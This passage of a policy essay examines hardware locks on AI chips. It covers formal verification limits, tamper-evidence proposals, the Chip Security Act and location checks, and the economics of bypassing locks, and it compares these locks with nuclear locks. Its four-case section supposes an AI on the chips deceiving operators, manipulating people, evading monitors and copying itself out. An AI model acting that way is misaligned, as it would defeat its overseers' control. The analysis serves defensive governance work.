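Andrew Dickson focused on this gap in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that any guarantee about the physical world is only as good as the model behind it. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to rule out certain faults in the landing software, but this guaranteed nothing about the landing itself. Dickson cited an analysis that attributed about 20% of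 the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave the other 80%.

Similarly, a proof might show that a chip design never runs an unlicensed program, but not that the design describes every physical effect an attacker could exploit. The owner would also have to know that the chip in the server matches the design in the proof, without defects or hidden back doors. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available techniques for checking this and found that none gives sufficient protection on its own. Dickson concluded that guarantees about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection.

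Some of his other objections matter less for chips. He doubted that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, because that would require a model of the human body. A chip that checks for a valid licence does not have to predict what its user will do, so its specification can be much simpler.

Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's post that engineers build bridges that last for centuries by following rules based on models with known limits. With a machine-checked proof, anyone could verify that a design follows those rules without trusting the designer. Another commenter answered that the rules are written for engineers who want the bridge to stand, and that someone who wanted it to collapse could follow them and still build one that collapses. Omohundro agreed that current engineering practice would probably not withstand powerful adversaries.

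Omohundro's own example of the problem was Rowhammer, an attack in which software exploits an electrical effect in memory chips to alter data it should not have access to. A model of the memory as ones and zeros leaves this effect out. He proposed modelling the effect and then generating programs that provably never trigger it. That would be an improvement, but it is possible only because researchers already know about Rowhammer. People who test safes are in much the same position when they add a tool to a standard after burglars have started using it.

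Omohundro also accepted that designers cannot prevent all physical failures and can only limit their probability. The proofs he wants would apply to a specified class of adversaries, which is a more modest aim than the guarantees described in the 2023 paper. Designers would have to state which attackers a proof covers, as they do for a delay rating. But a proof would show that a more intelligent attacker within that class does no better than a stupid one, which three months of unsuccessful testing cannot establish.

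One of Tegmark and Omohundro's premises looks much stronger than it did in 2023, when they described writing verified code and proving it correct as the two really hard steps. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof, found with the company's AI, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it as correct the next day after several independent checks.

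If AI can produce proofs like that, proving the firmware of a small security module correct may soon be routine. The modelling gap remains, however. The axioms of mathematics define the numbers that the Riemann hypothesis is about, but a chip is a physical object, and better theorem proving does not reveal an electrical effect that the chip's specification leaves out. AI might help engineers discover such effects, but it could also help attackers discover them.

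### Proposals that combine resistance with inspection

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from running unless the chip had valid, up-to-date firmware and, where required, a current operating licence, which the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. CNAS warned that commercial versions of this technology typically do not protect against a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, as the 2025 attacks on server processors later confirmed.

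CNAS asks for different levels of resistance in minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. It recommends first making chips *tamper-evident*, so that an attack leaves a permanent trace. Tamper evidence could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. Later chips would move towards *tamper-proofing*, which would make inspections less necessary. In January 2024, CNAS estimated that leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security with 18 months to four years of work.

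A tamper-evident chip does not have to resist an attack for long, but the attack must be hard to hide. The US government's rules for containers also distinguish between breaking in and breaking in unnoticed. If a bypass takes ten minutes but hiding the damage takes 2,000 hours, inspectors who visit every month have a good chance of finding the damage. A useful rating for such a chip would therefore include the time needed to conceal an attack.

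RAND, an American research institute, studied two narrower mechanisms. *Offline licensing* requires a chip to have a fresh licence but not a permanent internet connection. A *fixed set* restricts fast communication to a designated group of chips, so that nobody can combine them into a much larger cluster. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends pursuing both alongside more ambitious hardware. For the same bypass cost per chip, a fixed set may protect better than offline licensing against someone trying to train a large model, because a chip freed from its fixed set is not much use until the attacker has freed many others, whereas a chip freed from its licence is useful immediately.

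The most demanding proposal is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system in the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip and produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done and would do. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses a secure enclosure to protect the processor, and both built-in and retrofitted versions.

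The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), an earlier outline of the idea, requires that there be "no technically viable means to bypass the check", even by highly sophisticated tampering, without making the device permanently inoperable. The goal is denial, as with the later nuclear locks that disable the weapon, and it is equally hard to verify in both cases.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes building thousands of security blocks into each chip, each of which checks for authorization separately, because an off-switch in firmware may have a single point of failure. This would increase the work needed to attack each chip. If a chip had 2,000 blocks and an attacker needed a minute to disable each one, disabling them all would take more than 33 hours, and the attacker would have to repeat the work on the next chip. But if all the blocks shared a flaw in how they checked the licence,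 a single forged licence might pass every check.

The proposals ask for quite different kinds of protection:

| Proposal | Resistance it asks for | What happens if an attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Tegmark and Omohundro | Proof that sensors detect every possible attack, or at least every attack of a specified kind | The device should already have erased its keys or disabled itself |
| CNAS, first stage | A permanent trace of tampering | Inspectors find the trace |
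| CNAS, later stage | Tamper-proofing | Inspections become less necessary but may continue |
| *flex HEGs memo* | No viable bypass that leaves the device working | No fallback in the stated requirement |

As worded, none of these requirements includes a number of hours or an attack cost. CNAS did recommend that the US Commerce Department work out the necessary features by analysing specific attackers in different export settings.

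### Chip-security legislation and location checks

The US Congress is considering a less ambitious measure, the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The act was introduced in May 2025, and in mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The final text of the defence bill was due in December.

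Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March. It would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether anyone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits. Companies would have to report evidence of tampering. The bill therefore deals mainly with detection, and a chip could comply without a lock that resists its owner.

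Stronger mechanisms could take much longer. The department would have two years to assess them and up to two more to require them, so if the bill became law in December 2026, they might not be mandatory until about the end of 2030. Rehman, who claims no legal experience, also objects that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced. The criticism seems fair, because a site owner who knows the audit date can move the evidence beforehand.

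The industry has given mixed accounts of whether location checks are feasible. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but had put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy memo, partly supports Foster's account, because it describes one kind of location check as possible with functions that advanced chips already have.

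That check measures how long a signal takes to reach the chip and come back. A trusted server sends a challenge, and the chip signs a reply with its secret key. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within two milliseconds of the challenge, whoever sent it is at most 300 kilometres away. A late reply may mean that the chip is far away or that the network is slow.

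No attacker, however intelligent, can send a signal faster than light, so this is the kind of guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro want. But the measurement shows only where the key is. An attacker who extracted the key from the chip could leave it on a computer near the server and ship the chip to another continent. The check is therefore only as reliable as the chip's protection of its key, which again depends on the bypass cost.

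### Four cases

How delay helps depends on whether anyone inspects the site and whether the attacker is a group of people with AI tools or the AI running on the chips. The response times in this table are rough judgements because nobody has measured them for enforcement hardware.

| Case | Who could detect the attack | Who could respond | Likely speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected site, people using AI | Inspectors who find traces of tampering | The inspecting authority, by seizing chips or closing the site | Weeks or months |
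| Uninspected site, people using AI | Perhaps a licence issuer, if a location check fails | The issuer, by refusing new licences | Possibly never |
| Inspected site, AI on the chips | The operator's monitoring systems | The operator, by cutting the power | Seconds to hours |
| Uninspected site, AI on the chips | The operator, if loyal and not deceived | The operator, or a distant licence issuer | Minutes to never |

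**People using AI at an inspected site.** Suppose a bypass takes three weeks and inspectors come every 60 days. Attackers who start just after one visit have 39 days to use the chips before the next. If AI halves the bypass time, they gain about ten more days. The greater danger is that AI helps them hide the damage, because they could then keep using the chips after the inspection.

Inspectors can open a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 100 chips out of 10,000 show traces of tampering, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If the attackers altered only ten, the chance falls to about 26%, but ten chips are also much less useful to them. Visits can also be randomly timed. If the chance of a visit is one in 60 each day, attackers have a 70% chance of going three weeks without an inspection, but only about a 5% chance of going six months.

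Delay can be enough for hardware that restrains AI if the harm builds up slowly. For example, if training a dangerous model would take 120 days, inspectors who come every 60 days can stop it halfway. But inspections that far apart don't help against someone who needs the chips for only an afternoon.

People who use AI to attack the hardware at an uninspected site can work without interruption, ruin chips for practice and wait for better AI models. A licence issuer that learns of the attack can withhold licences, but this has no effect once the bypass works. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) envisages protection against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, and such attackers would have their greatest advantage at an uninspected site.

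Delay could still be enough if it outlasted the chip's usefulness. If a chip is useful for five years and a bypass takes four, the attackers get one year of use. If AI speeds up the research so that the bypass takes one year, they get four. Chip evaluators treat an attack that takes several years as impractical, but AI could make the same attack practical during the chip's lifetime.

The AI running on the chips at an inspected site cannot physically attack an enclosure unless it controls a robot or gets help from a person, so the enclosure's strength matters little otherwise. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that advanced AI could manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail. Without a robot or human help, the AI would have to attack through software, and a proof that the security module's firmware is correct would be most valuable against that kind of attack. The Rowhammer attack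 shows that software can sometimes exploit physical effects too.

Visits every 60 days would be far too slow. In the AI Security Institute's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours to break into a hardened company network. A chip's security module is a different target, but the result suggests that defenders may have to respond within hours. If a monitor outside the AI's control raised an alarm within ten minutes and an automatic switch cut the power five minutes later, the lock would need to hold for only 15 minutes after the attack began.

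Hardware that restrains an AI is the case most like a guarded nuclear base, because the people on the site want the lock to hold. Delay can be enough if the attack is detected early and the AI can't interfere with the monitor or the switch. An AI that prepared its attack without raising an alarm would have as much time as it needed.

**The AI running on the chips at an uninspected site.** A loyal operator could use the same monitor and switch, but outsiders would have to take the operator's word for it. If the operator helps the AI, or the AI deceives the operator, the AI can research a bypass while people do the physical work. They also have the target hardware to experiment on. A licence that expires daily would let a distant issuer stop the chips within a day, but only until the AI and its helpers found a bypass.

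Delay is weakest when the issuer cannot rely on the operator. The issuer would then need something close to denial, or would have to keep the chips away from that operator. Even denial would not stop an AI that had already copied itself to computers without locks.

### A fleet of chips

The break-even formula shows how much AI could change the economics. In an invented example, an unlicensed chip earns its holder $20 a day for 500 days, or $10,000. Finding a bypass costs human researchers $20 million, and applying it costs $2,000 per chip. The attackers break even at 2,500 chips, which is $20,000,000 / ($10,000 − $2,000).

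Now suppose AI makes the research ten times cheaper but leaves the physical work unchanged. The break-even number falls to 250.

| Attacker | Gain or loss with human research | Gain or loss with AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler with 1,000 chips | −$12 million | +$6 million |
| Company with 10,000 chips | +$60 million | +$78 million |

The company had a reason to attack even without AI. For the smuggler, AI turns a large loss into a profit, so cheaper research could greatly increase the number of possible attackers. If every chip needed new research, neither attacker would make money, even with AI doing the research for $2 million per chip. The research would have to cost less than $8,000 per chip, which is 2,500 times less than human researchers cost.

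Inspection affects the attackers' profit more than the research cost does. If inspectors stop the use of each chip after 60 days, it earns $1,200, less than the $2,000 spent on bypassing it, so the attackers lose money on every chip even if AI makes the research free. In this example, finding bypassed chips within 100 days makes the attack unprofitable.

This protection depends on the physical work staying expensive. If AI or robots cut the cost per chip to $500, inspectors would have to find the chips within 25 days to be sure the attack was unprofitable. If they took 60 days, each chip would yield $700 after the cost of the bypass, and anyone with more than about 2,857 chips could recover the $2 million spent on research. The company would gain $5 million, while the smuggler would still lose $1.3 million.

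The formula is of little use for assessing a government that wants the chips for military purposes and, like a terrorist group with a stolen nuclear weapon, doesn't care whether the attack is profitable. Inspectors could still help if the government had agreed to admit them and feared the consequences of getting caught.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds and where it fails

There seems to be no detailed published comparison of enforcement hardware and PALs. The closest parallel is the American weapons on allied bases around 1960. An uninspected data centre is like the harder case that Jerome Wiesner described in 1962, in which a foreign power has already seized the weapon. He did not think a lock that only delayed an attacker could deal with that case.

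If a failed bypass attempt disables the device, a thief with one stolen weapon has only one chance, but a company with 10,000 chips can ruin 100 of them while looking for a bypass and lose only 1% of its fleet. A disabling response therefore protects chips much less than weapons, unless the attacker has to repeat the risky part of the attack on every chip.

The large number of chips also helps the defender, because independent researchers can buy one and attack it, which they cannot do with a nuclear lock. Outsiders could therefore check the claims made for enforcement hardware. CNAS recommended rewards for people who find vulnerabilities, and a public prize for finding them in existing AI chips. The security module that CNAS proposes could also force chips to install a fix, although this would not help if the flaw was in the hardware.

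A nuclear lock has to prevent a single event. Most uses of AI chips are continuous, so a bypass discovered after a month may have caused only a month of harm. Winn Schwartau's exposure time (detection time plus response time) therefore suits these uses quite well. It is unsuitable when a short period of use is enough to cause irreversible harm, such as when an AI copies itself elsewhere. In those cases, the chip's lock has to meet much the same standard as a nuclear lock.

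False disablement is usually less serious for chips than for nuclear weapons. If one chip in 1,000 disabled itself by mistake each year, the owner of 10,000 would have to replace ten, whereas a weapon that disabled itself in wartime could be impossible to replace in time. But chips that depend on the same licence issuer can all fail together. If licences last an hour and the issuer's computers are down for six, all the chips stop. Week-long licences would avoid this, but a refusal to renew might then take a week to take effect.

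Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that attackers could exploit self-disabling parts to shut down hardware. If hospitals or power grids came to depend on AI, their operators would have the same objection to enforcement hardware that General Lemnitzer had to the first nuclear locks, and they might look for ways around the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro repeat, as an example of poor security, the doubtful story that missile launch codes were set to eight zeros. If the story is true, even a lock with a perfect proof would have opened for anyone who entered eight zeros.
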